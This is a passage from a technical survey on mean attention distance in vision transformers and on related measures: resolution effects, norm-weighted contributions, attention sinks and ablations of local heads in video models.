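Nguyen and colleagues also plot the attention offset. They conclude from the first-layer offsets that the pixel model attends to regions far from the query, but add that the overall "size" of the attention, as measured by mean attention distance, can still be small in this layer.

The two statements cannot both be true of the same head if its weights add up to 1, because the offset is never larger than the mean attention distance. If a head's mean attention distance is 0.05 of the image width, its centre of attention is at most that far from the query. In sorted plots, the curve of offsets also cannot rise above the curve of distances for the same layer.

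Other definitions would allow the combination:

- "Size" could mean the spread of attention around its own centre. A head that attends to one pixel half an image away has a spread of zero and an offset of 0.5, but its mean attention distance is also 0.5.
- The offset could run to the most strongly attended pixel instead of the centre of attention. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to a pixel ten steps away and divides the rest equally over the five-by-five block around the query. Its mean attention distance is about 0.10, but its strongest target is 0.36 away.
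- The distance could leave out the class token without renormalising, while the offset renormalises. A head with 90% of its attention on the class token and 10% on a pixel half an image away would then have a distance of 0.05 and an offset of 0.5.

The remark could also describe different heads, some local and some not. The first definition seems closest to what Nguyen and colleagues had in mind, since they interpret mean attention distance as the size of a receptive field. However, the distance is measured from the query, so it combines how far away the attended region is with how large it is.

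### Pixels, patches and fractions of the image

Changing the image size raises a similar problem of definition. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tune a model on larger images, they keep the patch size fixed, so the number of patches grows. With 16-pixel patches, going from 224 to 384 pixels enlarges the grid from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24 and raises the uniform baseline from 116.5 to 200 pixels.

| Attention of every query patch | Pixels, 224-pixel image | Pixels, 384-pixel image | Fraction of width, 224 | Fraction of width, 384 |
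|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the patch beside it | 16 | 16 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| All on a patch two steps away, then three steps away in the larger image | 32 | 48 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Spread equally over all patches | 116.5 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The second head becomes more global when distance is measured in pixels, but more local when it is measured as a fraction of the image width. This happens whenever the distance in pixels grows by a smaller factor than the image width, which here grows by a factor of 1.71.

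Attention distance is better measured as a fraction of image width when the larger image is an enlarged version of the same photograph, because every object grows with the image. Pixels are the better unit when the larger image shows a wider scene at the same scale, since objects then keep their size in pixels.

Mannes and colleagues measure distance in patches, which is proportional to distance in pixels as long as the patch size is fixed. Santiago Toledo and Martínez avoid part of the problem by giving all their datasets an 8 by 8 grid, with 4-pixel patches for the 32-pixel CIFAR images and 8-pixel patches for the 64-pixel Tiny-ImageNet images. Their normalised distances share a baseline, although the same value represents twice as many pixels in Tiny-ImageNet. Their scale would be less suitable for comparing grids of different sizes, because the baseline for uniform attention, divided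 by the diagonal between opposite corner patches, falls from 0.42 on an 8 by 8 grid to 0.40 on a 14 by 14 grid and 0.38 on a 24 by 24 grid.

Dividing each distance by the uniform baseline for its own grid removes this last difference. Whatever the unit, the measure still omits distances within a patch, because a head attends to each patch as a whole. If each 16-pixel patch were split into four 8-pixel patches, a head that had attended only to the query patch could attend equally to all four parts. Its mean attention distance would rise from zero to 6.8 pixels, although it still attended to the same area.

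### Models with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels

Walmer and colleagues compared patch sizes in the supplement to their study of training methods. All 20 models received 224-pixel images, so the patch grid ranged from 7 by 7 for 32-pixel patches to 28 by 28 for 8-pixel patches. Their unit-square scale can be read in two ways, and only one keeps the uniform baseline nearly constant across these grids.

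| Patch width (pixels) | Grid | Nearest other patch, as a fraction of image width | Baseline as a fraction of image width | Baseline if the outermost patch centres lie on the square's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 × 28 | 0.036 | 0.521 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 | 0.071 | 0.520 | 0.560 |
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 0.143 | 0.516 | 0.602 |

Each model's layer averages followed the curve typical of its training method at every patch size. A change of about 0.06 in the baseline would not create or remove the early dip, because all layers of a model share the same grid.

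The evidence on patch size is limited despite the number of models. Only the supervised and DINO groups include 8-pixel patches, and only the supervised and CLIP groups include 32-pixel patches. The MAE models use 14- or 16-pixel patches, and the MoCo and BEiT models all use 16-pixel patches.

Models with similar distance curves also had different attention maps. The scattered positions that attract attention in the later layers of the supervised and CLIP models were less prominent with 32-pixel patches, and some heads attended to the main object instead. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the scattered pattern may be a sign of overfitting, because it was weaker in models with fewer tokens.

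### How more patches dilute attention

The patch-size comparison used models trained separately for each grid. If a trained model receives a larger image without further training, its attention can spread simply because softmax divides the same total among more patches. Suppose $k$ nearby patches have attention scores that are $g$ higher than those of all the others. On a grid of $N$ patches, the nearby ones together receive a share of

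$$S = \frac{k e^{g}}{k e^{g} + N - k}$$

If nine nearby patches each score 4 higher than every other patch, they receive 72% of the head's attention on the 14 by 14 grid, 46% on the 24 by 24 grid, and 14% on a 56 by 56 grid, which corresponds to an 896-pixel image. The head scores patches by the same rule on all three grids.

If every query patch favours itself and the patches that touch it in this way, mean attention distance rises from about 49 pixels on the smallest grid to about 120 on the middle one. It also rises as a fraction of the image width, from 0.22 to 0.31, so changing the unit does not remove the increase.

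This example assumes that the number of favoured patches stays at nine. In an enlarged photograph, the same part of the scene would cover about 26 patches on the 24 by 24 grid. If all of them kept their higher scores, their share would stay at 72%. Bruce (2026) makes the same point about attention entropy in *Spread Too Thin*, noting that copying every patch $k$ times raises entropy by $\ln k$ but leaves the total weight on each region of the image unchanged.

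#### Measured dilution

Bruce measured the class token's attention to patches in six public classifiers as the image grew from 224 to 896 pixels per side, giving 16 times as many patches. The highest score barely changed. The entropy $H$ rose by 0.98 to 1.00 for each unit increase in the log of the number of patches. Measured by $e^H$, attention spread over 15 to 16 times as many patches, which covered about the same share of the image as before.

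This is close to what copying every patch would produce. The images were enlarged crops with no added detail, so the higher entropy does not show that attention moved to more distant parts of the scene. Mean attention distance would help distinguish the two cases, but it would have to be computed from the patches' own attention.

The models nevertheless lost a lot of accuracy. DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT, fell from 79.9% to 31.3% on the enlarged crops. To counter dilution, Bruce multiplied all attention scores by

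$$\lambda = \frac{\ln N}{\ln N_{\mathrm{tr}}}$$

where $N$ is now the number of all tokens, including the class token, and $N_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the number during training. For a 384-pixel image, $\lambda$ is 1.20. In the example with nine nearby patches, this would raise their share from 46% to 66%, still short of the original 72%.

The multiplier raised DeiT-S from 31.3% to 53.2% without any training. Much of this improvement came from local heads, which Bruce defines as heads with at least half their patch attention on the three-by-three block around the query patch at the training resolution. Rescaling only these heads gained 15.1 percentage points, while rescaling only the others gained 5.8.

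Local attention cannot be the whole explanation, because the multiplier also helped models that Bruce trained himself, which had almost no local heads. Copying every token inside the network lowered their scores by at most 2.3 points, while enlarging the images lowered them by 24.7. Most of the loss therefore came from something other than repeated tokens, such as changes in what each patch contains or in how the model represents that patch's position.

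#### The class token's share at higher resolution

A larger image has more patches but still only one class token, so the class token's share of attention tends to fall. If a patch gives the class token half its attention at 224 pixels, and doubling the image's width and height turns every patch into four identical ones, that share drops to 20%. Code that leaves out the class token without renormalising would then count 80% of the attention instead of 50%. The mean distance as a fraction of image width would rise by 60%, even if attention among the patches stayed on the same regions.

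Training at several resolutions may reduce this effect. DINOv2's training included images up to 518 pixels wide. Bruce found that the share of its attention going to registers hardly fell as image width increased from 224 to 336 pixels, but fell much faster above 518 pixels.

### Position encoding and changing resolution

A head's attention distance on a larger grid also depends on how the model encodes position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate the learned position vectors to fit the new grid. At 384 pixels, the vector that was originally one patch away is about 1.7 patches away. If a head attends to that vector, its attention distance would stay the same as a fraction of the image width but rise from 16 to about 27 pixels.

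Rotary models, which encode position by rotation, can keep using patches as the unit of position when resolution increases. The same kind of head would then keep an attention distance of 16 pixels, which would be a smaller fraction of the larger image. Two heads that behave identically at 224 pixels could therefore have different attention distances at 384 pixels solely because their models encode position differently.

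In *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, Heo, Park and colleagues (2024) measured attention distance in Base models with each kind of encoding. At the training resolution of 224 pixels, the rotary models had longer distances in the middle layers and shorter ones in the second layer and the later layers. The pattern was similar at other resolutions, but the differences were larger. Entropy followed a similar pattern.

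These comparisons are easier to interpret than those across image sizes, because both models have the same grid and baseline at each resolution. Heo and colleagues suggest that the wider attention contributes to better performance. On 512-pixel images, a small rotary model reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an ordinary one, but this does not show that the longer distances caused the gain.

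Rotary encoding does not prevent the loss of accuracy at much higher resolutions either. In Bruce's tests at 896 pixels, the accuracy of a rotary Base model fell from 83.7% to 56.9%, and the multiplier raised it to 67.4%.

A head's attention pattern can also change at higher resolutions. *LookHere* shows attention maps of comparable heads in several models, averaged over 5,000 images with the query patch in the centre. At 224 pixels, heads in two models with other position encodings attended to the area above the query. At higher resolutions, both also attended to other parts of the image. The corresponding head in the paper's own design, which restricts it to a fixed direction, still attended to the area above the query.

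*LookHere* also tested how strongly a model should favour nearby patches as the grid grows. Its design and an earlier one, 2D-ALiBi, both lower attention scores in proportion to distance in patches. For attention to cover the same fraction of a 1,024-pixel image as of a 224-pixel one, this penalty would have to shrink to 0.22 times its original strength. The best setting was 0.6 times for *LookHere* and 1.6 times for 2D-ALiBi, so neither model worked best when its attention range grew in proportion to the image.

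## BERT's value vectors, and distance weighted by what each patch contributes

Mean attention distance rests on the assumption that a patch with twice the attention weight supplies twice as much information. This fails when value vectors differ in length, because a head multiplies each patch's value vector by its attention weight before adding the result to the query patch. A patch that receives most of a head's attention can therefore supply very little if its value vector is short.

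Written out in full, one head adds the following vector to token $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad u_j = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the attention layer for token $j$, and $W_V$ and $b_V$ turn it into the value vector. $W_O$ is the head's part of the layer's output matrix. In a Base model, it converts the value vector from 64 entries to 768, the size of a token. The result, $u_j$, is the projected value vector. Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij}u_j$, which has length $A_{ij}\lVert u_j \rVert$.

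### High weights and short vectors in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring these lengths instead of the weights alone, which they call norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT-Base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. Each passage had two paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

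The projected value vectors varied considerably in length. Within a head, the standard deviation was on average 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation came from the projection matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. The vectors entering the attention layers varied in length by only 12%.

The variation in vector length matters more because the tokens with the highest attention weights tended to have the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

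Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's heads give separators very high attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected the words BERT predicted. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to add. Separators and punctuation do contribute little when contributions are measured by vector length, which supports this suggestion.

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, a pattern that barely showed in the attention weights. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the contrast is smaller among ordinary words.

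These results show that weights and contributions differ, but not which describes the model better. To compare them, Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model and a set of reference word pairs. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight, or to the one with the longest contribution after summing the vectors from all heads in a layer. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. The error rate with weights varied quite a lot across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, but contributions also did better on average over all layers (60.4% against 68.5%) and in a model with twice as many heads. Many of the mistakes with weights came from the end-of-sentence token, which had high weights and short vectors.

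### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

Even the length of a contribution says little about its effect until it is compared with the vector already there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore included the residual connection and layer normalisation, a step that rescales every token vector. Their context-mixing ratio is

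$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{sum of vectors from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{sum of vectors from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{sum of vectors from token } i \rVert}$$

A ratio of 100% would mean the new vector comes entirely from other tokens. The table gives the averages for BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages.

| Parts of the layer included | Measured by | Context-mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|
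| Attention | Weights | 97.1% |
| Attention | Vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention and residual connection | Weights, with both parts assumed equal | 48.6% |
| Attention and residual connection | Vector lengths | 22.3% |
| Attention, residual connection and normalisation | Vector lengths | 18.8% |

The residual connection causes the largest drop. Attention adds a short vector to a long one, partly because the value and output matrices shorten their input (to about 88% of its length, by a rough estimate) and partly because heads give much of their attention to tokens with short vectors. The ratio was also lower in later layers. Similarly, the patch tokens in Raghu and colleagues' vision transformers changed least in the upper half of the network.

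The last row does not apply directly to images. BERT normalises each token after adding the attention output, whereas most vision transformers normalise before attention. In those models, normalisation affects the value vectors, so $\lVert u_j \rVert$ already includes its effect.

### Contribution-weighted distance

Norm-based analysis suggests a simple change to mean attention distance. Each attention weight is multiplied by the length of the patch's projected value vector, and the products are rescaled to sum to 1 for each query patch:

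$$B_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\lVert u_j\rVert}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_{in}\lVert u_n\rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} B_{ij}^{(m)}\, d_{ij}$$

The result, $C$, is the contribution-weighted distance. As before, the sums include only patches, so the share of the class token and any registers must be reported separately.

Suppose a query patch gives 60% of its attention to a patch ten steps away and 40% to a neighbour, and the distant patch's value vector is much shorter than the neighbour's.

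| Attended patch | Distance (patches) | Attention weight | Vector length | Weight × length | Share of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant patch | 10 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Neighbour | 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 77% |

The mean attention distance is 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 1, or 6.4 patches, which is close to the uniform baseline of 7.3. The contribution-weighted distance is 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 1, or about 3.1 patches, because the adjacent patch contributes most to the head's output even though the distant patch receives more attention. Swapping the two vector lengths would raise the contribution-weighted distance to 8.9 patches.

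The size and direction of the change follow from a short formula. For one query patch,

$$C_i = \tilde r_i + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lVert u\rVert, d)}{\overline{\lVert u \rVert}}$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the renormalised mean attention distance, and the covariance and the average length are both weighted by attention. The distance falls when the more distant of the attended patches have shorter vectors. If all vectors have the same length, the covariance is zero and the two measures agree.

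By the same formula, if attention is uniform over the 14 by 14 grid and vector lengths vary by 22%, the BERT average, the correction changes a query patch's mean attention distance by less than one patch width. A large change requires a head to concentrate its attention on patches with unusually short or long vectors.

The measure takes little extra computation because the length $\lVert u_j\rVert$ is the same for every query patch, so each head needs only 196 additional numbers per image. However, the published code for mean attention distance takes only the attention weights as input, so users would also have to save the value vectors and the output matrix.

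With rescaling, a head that adds almost nothing still gets an ordinary distance. Reporting the average total contribution, $\sum_j A_{ij}\lVert u_j\rVert$, next to the distance would identify such heads.

### Short value vectors in vision transformers

Vision transformers also have heads that give high weights to short value vectors. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) examined a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet. One head in its last layer gave most of its attention to a few uninformative patches, many of them in the background, whose value vectors were distinctly shorter than those of other patches. The difference in length was smaller than for BERT's separators. Bondarenko and colleagues think this may be due to the model's size or its shorter training.

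The difference was much larger at the sinks with near-zero value vectors that Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2. In the largest model, these sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers, and their value vectors were less than 0.2 times the usual length. In the earlier example of a head that splits its attention equally between the query patch and a sink in the corner of the grid, a ratio of 0.2 would lower the distance from 80 pixels to 27.

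A sink with a short value vector can still be important to the model. When Fesser and colleagues set the value vectors of these sinks to zero, the final patch tokens hardly changed. Removing the attention to the sinks had a much larger effect. Without the sink, other tokens receive its share of the attention, and the head adds vectors it would otherwise have left out.

*VisiPruner* (2025) describes a similar redistribution in a language model that also takes images as input. The model's visual sinks had high attention weights and short value vectors. In one example, removing the visual sinks freed 5.3% of the attention, almost all of which went to sinks in the text.

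#### Existing uses of norm-weighted attention

Researchers have used norm-weighted attention on images mainly to map which pixels affect a prediction. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer to predict from a road scene whether a car can move forward, slow down or turn. To make their maps, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector, used gradients to select what mattered for a particular action, and averaged over several copies of the image with added noise. They report better maps than five other methods, but the comparison does not show how much the vector lengths helped, because they combined all these steps.

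*Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for a model in which patches communicate through a set of learned "core" tokens. It weights each core's attention to the patches by vector length, sums across the heads, and shows the results as coloured maps. The queries in these maps are cores instead of patches, and the maps do not include a distance.

No vision study appears to have reported contribution-weighted distance for individual heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez, for example, still calculated distance from attention weights alone in 2026. It is therefore unknown how many of the heads researchers have called global would look local under the new measure.

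In *MEROS*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured attention in DINOv3 on five high-resolution photographs, each 2,048 pixels wide with 16,384 patches. They divided each image into tiles of 16 by 16 patches and counted every patch outside the query patch's tile as distant. In the two layers they measured, distant patches held a median of 72% to 90% of the attention. Uniform attention would give them about 98%, so the heads favoured nearby patches.

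These percentages are shares of attention weight, and Yu and colleagues do not report the corresponding contributions. They did find that models work almost as well with a fixed random sample of the distant patches, if each sampled patch gets a higher weight to make up for the missing ones. Across 17 tests of labeling image regions, this lowered the score by a median of 0.17 points. The sample approximately preserves the distant patches' total contribution, so these results do not show whether that total is large or small.

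### What the length of a vector leaves out

Contribution-weighted distance does not account for vectors that cancel. If a query patch splits its attention equally between a neighbour and a patch ten steps away, and their projected value vectors are equal and opposite, the head adds nothing at the query patch. The contribution-weighted distance is still 5.5 patches, because it is calculated from the vectors' individual lengths, not the length of their sum.

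When a single token receives nearly all the attention, there is little room for this. Fesser and colleagues proved a limit for a sink that receives at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of a query's attention:

$$\lVert u_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon\, u_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here $\delta$ is the length of the head's output and $u_{\max}$ is the length of the longest vector. The sink adds a vector of length at least $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u_s\rVert$, and all the other tokens together can cancel at most $\varepsilon\, u_{\max}$ of it. If the output is zero and the sink receives 95% of the attention, its vector can be at most 5% as long as the longest one. If the sink receives 60%, the other tokens can cancel a sink vector up to 67% as long as the longest one.

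In a small experiment, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and to reproduce the others. To output zero, the head learned to attend to a sink whose value vector was close to zero, rather than combine value vectors that cancelled out. Real heads with widely spread attention may behave differently.

When a head spreads its attention over many patches, their contributions are likely to partly cancel, because vectors that point in different directions add up to less than the sum of their lengths. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the value vectors of ordinary tokens in two families of language models. Suppose the same holds for a vision head that spreads 80% of its attention over thousands of distant patches and gives the other 20% to one neighbour, and that every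 value vector has length 1. The lengths of the distant contributions add up to 0.80, but their sum is a vector of length about 0.25, only slightly longer than the neighbour's contribution of 0.20.

The outputs of different heads can also cancel, because the layer adds them. The context-mixing ratio accounts for this by adding the vectors of all heads before measuring the length of the sum, but it gives no separate result for each head.

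#### Directions that later layers do not read

A vector's length depends equally on every direction, but later layers may be highly sensitive to some directions and insensitive to others. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, which completely removes any contribution that adds the same number to every entry. In a vision transformer that normalises tokens before each later step, such a contribution could be very long and still have no effect.

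Short vectors can also matter because of their direction. In the language models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* examines, sinks had vectors 3 to 10 times shorter than usual, but these pointed slightly away from the vectors of other tokens.

#### Vectors that all patches share

Suppose every projected value vector is the sum of a shared vector $c$ and a part $e_j$ specific to patch $j$. Because the attention weights over all tokens sum to 1, the head's output is

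$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(c + e_j) = c + \sum_j A_{ij}\, e_j$$

The head adds $c$ in full wherever it attends, so $c$ carries no information about any particular place. But $c$ still adds to the length of every vector, which can hide differences between patches. In the earlier example, suppose the specific parts for the patches ten steps and one step away have lengths 0.2 and 1.0, respectively. Adding a shared vector of length 3 at right angles to both raises the contribution-weighted distance from 3.1 to 6.3 patches, close to the mean attention distance of 6.4.

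Part of the shared vector comes from the bias $b_V$, which is the same for every token. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the bias that a layer adds after combining its heads, arguing that a fixed vector is irrelevant to how tokens interact. The same argument applies to $b_V$, but their formula includes it in the length of each token's vector.

Subtracting the average projected value vector before measuring lengths would remove the shared part $c$. But a sink whose projected value vector is close to zero would then count as a large contributor, because it differs from the average by almost the full length of $c$. In one sense this is correct, since attending to the sink prevents the head from adding $c$. The corrected length describes how the output depends on where the head attends, while the uncorrected length describes what a patch adds.

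Weighting by the length of the value vectors would also not correct for the DINOv2 sinks that add much the same vector to many tokens in every image. Their value vectors have a normal length, so the weighting would barely change the mean distance of a head that attends to one, even though the head collects little information about the sink's location.

### Contributions by distance in a language model

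An alternative is to group tokens by distance and add up their vectors before measuring anything. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention*, did this for Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 32 layers. They divided the preceding text into 29 bins of 64 tokens each, up to 1,856 tokens back. For each query token $i$ and bin $b$, they calculated

$$m_i^{(b)} = \sum_{j \in b} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

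where $v_j$ is the value vector before the output projection. They collected 24,000 of these sums for every head and bin, then counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the variation among them. The number generally fell with distance, so contributions from distant text varied in fewer ways than those from nearby text.

Wang and colleagues then trained small language models in which tokens more than about 128 positions back passed through a bottleneck a quarter of the usual width. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, averaged 99.7% of the ordinary model's over three training runs. Applying the same bottleneck to all tokens raised it to 103.8%. These models therefore needed less detail from distant text than from nearby text.

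The number of directions does not measure how much distant tokens contribute, because the count would stay the same if every vector in a bin were ten times longer. Text also differs from images, where neighbouring patches often look alike and distance extends in two dimensions.

The same grouping would nevertheless work for a vision transformer, with rings around the query patch in place of bins. For each ring $b$, the length of the summed contributions is

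$$S_i(b) = \Big\lVert \sum_{j:\, d_{ij} \in b} A_{ij}\, u_j \Big\rVert$$

Plotting this length against distance would show how much a head draws from each ring after cancellation within that ring. Yu and colleagues already split each head's output into sums for the query patch's tile, the distant patches and the tokens without a position, so measuring the lengths of those sums would give a coarse version of the plot. Vectors from different rings could still cancel one another, and a shared vector would still inflate the length for every ring that receives much attention.

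## A 2026 ablation study of short-distance and long-distance heads in video models

Mean attention distance describes one attention step in one head, so a plot of distances cannot show whether a model depends on its local heads. To test this, Yang, Liu and Nie ranked the heads of four video transformers by distance and disabled them in groups in *Beyond Head Importance*. In the model they studied most closely, disabling the most local quarter of the heads harmed performance more than disabling the quarter that had seemed most important individually.

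### How the experiments worked

V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2 learn by reconstructing the hidden parts themselves. Each of the four models has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total. Each token represents a square patch over a few consecutive frames, and the tokens that cover the same frames form a 14 by 14 grid called a time slice.

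Yang and colleagues calculated two distances for each head. The spatial distance is the usual mean attention distance in pixels, ignoring time, and the temporal distance is measured in time slices. A head that always attends to the same spot in other slices therefore has a spatial distance of zero. The uniform baseline for spatial distance is still 116.5 pixels.

The study disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over all training videos and token positions. Every token then receives the same vector from that head, so later layers still get the constant part of its output but nothing specific to a video or position.

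After each ablation, they averaged the model's output tokens into one vector per video and trained a new linear classifier, or probe, on these vectors without retraining the model itself. The main task was to distinguish ten kinds of action, such as throwing, folding and pouring, with 720 training videos and 280 test videos.

They also estimated each head's importance. In each of 3,000 trials, they disabled 96 randomly chosen heads, a quarter of the total, and measured the loss of accuracy. A head's importance is the average loss over the trials in which they disabled it.

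### What happened without the local heads

The table gives the results for V-JEPA on the action task. The last two columns are from a further experiment that replaced each disabled head's attention with a fixed pattern.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss recovered with fixed patterns | Loss remaining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 96 with the shortest spatial distances | 43.6 | 56% | 19.2 |
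| The 96 ranked most important | 34.3 | 27% | 25.0 |

The two losses differ by 26 of the 280 test videos. The importance ranking even had an advantage, because it was based on losses on the same test videos.

The ranking can underestimate the value of a group of heads because it is based on random ablations. A trial that disables 96 random heads removes only about 24 of the 96 most local ones, and the other 72 may compensate. When all 96 are disabled, no heads from that group remain to compensate. This could happen with any group of heads that do similar work, so the larger loss does not by itself show that local heads work together across layers.

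Global heads also contribute. Disabling them first cost more accuracy than disabling the least important heads first.

#### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

To make the fixed patterns, Yang and colleagues averaged each head's attention over the training videos, then over all pairs of tokens with the same offset in time, row and column. The result is a three-dimensional version of the aligned attention maps that Walmer and colleagues made for images. A head with a fixed pattern attends to the same offsets in every video, as a convolution does, but still combines the current video's value vectors.

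The fixed patterns recovered 24.4 of the 43.6 points lost by ablating the spatially local heads, and 75% of the loss for the 96 heads with the shortest temporal distances. Much of what local heads do therefore does not require attention that adapts to the content. This agrees with d'Ascoli and colleagues' finding that a model can classify photographs well with frozen local attention in its first ten layers. The remaining loss could come from attention that depends on the content, or from attention that differs between the centre and the edges of the image, which a shared pattern cannot reproduce.

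#### The other three models

In V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, disabling a quarter of the heads also reduced performance on the action task more when they were the local heads than when they were the important ones. In VideoMAE, the two losses were similar. On a second task, recognising activities with musical instruments, the loss from disabling local heads was similar to or larger than the loss from disabling important heads in all three models.

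The instrument task is a weaker comparison because the heads were ranked by their importance for the action task, and the most important heads may differ between the two. In VideoMAE V2, the rankings for the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.17, and their top quarters shared 34 heads, compared with 24 expected by chance.

Across all four models, heads with shorter spatial distances tended to be more important on the action task. The relationship with temporal distance was weaker and varied between models.

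### Other explanations for the loss

Average distances were usually shortest in the middle layers, so removing the 96 most local heads probably removes a large share of the heads in those layers. Losing so many heads there could be especially damaging, whatever their distances. To test this, one could disable the four most local heads in every layer and compare the result with disabling the four most global ones. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

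Some of Yang and colleagues' results suggest that depth is not the whole explanation. Important heads were also most common in the middle or later-middle layers, yet disabling them did less damage. Distances varied a lot within layers too. When they predicted the importance of V-JEPA's heads from ten properties, spatial and temporal distance were among the three most useful, but depth was not. The predictions were weak, however, with a rank correlation of about 0.28 between predicted and actual importance.

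A short mean attention distance can also mean that a head attends mostly to the query patch itself. Such a head transforms each token without moving information between patches, and the model may need that transformation. Replacing the local heads' attention with attention to the query token alone would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from removing this transformation. If accuracy recovered as much as it did with the fixed patterns, the exchange of information between neighbouring patches would matter little.

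The probes also limit the conclusions, because they show whether a linear classifier can recover the answer from the averaged tokens, not whether the model uses that information. Yang and colleagues trained a new probe after every ablation, so a loss of accuracy means the information became harder to recover, not just that it moved to a different direction in the vector. The information could still be present in a form a linear classifier cannot use, or in differences between tokens that averaging removes.

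### How far a small change spreads

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether local heads can carry information across the image. They made two versions of V-JEPA, one that kept only the 192 heads with the shortest spatial distances and one that kept only the other 192. They then changed the central input token slightly and measured how much the other tokens changed in each layer.

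The change was 2% of the token's length. They added it in one run and subtracted it in another, and calculated

$$g(i) = \frac{\lVert F^{+}(i) - F^{-}(i) \rVert}{2\epsilon}$$

where $F^{+}(i)$ and $F^{-}(i)$ are the vectors of token $i$ in the two runs and $\epsilon$ is the length of the change. They averaged this over four directions of change and 174 videos. For the 52 tokens around the edge of the central token's time slice, they then divided the response in the local version by the response in the global version.

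In the early layers, the edge tokens responded more strongly in the global version. The local version's response rose relative to the global version's with depth, and was stronger in later layers. The final maps of the local version show responses in distant areas and in other time slices. Over successive layers, short-distance heads can therefore carry the effect of a change much further than the mean attention distance of any one of them.

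The ratio depends on overall response strength as well as reach. Responses in the global version were weaker overall, so the ratio could exceed 1 at the edge even if the change spread no further in the local version. Dividing each edge response by the total response over all tokens would correct for this.

The local version may also have an advantage because heads with short spatial distances in V-JEPA tend to have short temporal distances too. They therefore keep more of the change in its original time slice, which contains all 52 edge tokens. By contrast, a head that attends equally to all slices of an eight-slice video gives only an eighth of its attention to the central token's slice.

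### Why short steps reach far

Suppose every layer moves information by exactly one patch. After 12 layers it can be up to 12 patches away, but it will usually be much closer because steps in different directions partly cancel. If the directions are random and independent, the squared distances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n \rVert^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_l \rVert^2 = n$$

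Here $\Delta_l$ is the step in layer $l$. The root-mean-square distance after $n$ layers is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ patches, or about 3.5 patches after 12 layers and 4.9 after 24. With 16-pixel patches, 12 layers whose heads all have a mean attention distance of 16 pixels can typically spread information over 55 pixels.

Luo and colleagues explain the same effect in convolutional networks by counting paths. Suppose information in a single row can move one patch left, one patch right or stay where it is in each layer. Over 12 layers, only one path leads 12 patches to the left, while 73,789 lead back to the starting patch. The maximum reach grows in proportion to depth, but the typical spread grows only with the square root of depth. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) applies this reasoning to vision models with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, and also concludes that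 their range grows more slowly than their depth.

How far information travels depends heavily on the direction of attention in each layer. If the head in every layer attends to the patch on the left, the steps do not cancel, and after 12 layers all the information comes from 12 patches away. Mean attention distance is one patch per layer whether or not the steps cancel.

#### The effect of the residual connection

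The residual connection shortens the spread because part of each token stays where it is. If a share $\alpha$ of each token comes through it, the typical distance falls to $\sqrt{n(1-\alpha)}$ patches.

| Residual share $\alpha$ | Typical distance after 12 layers (patches) | After 24 layers (patches) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

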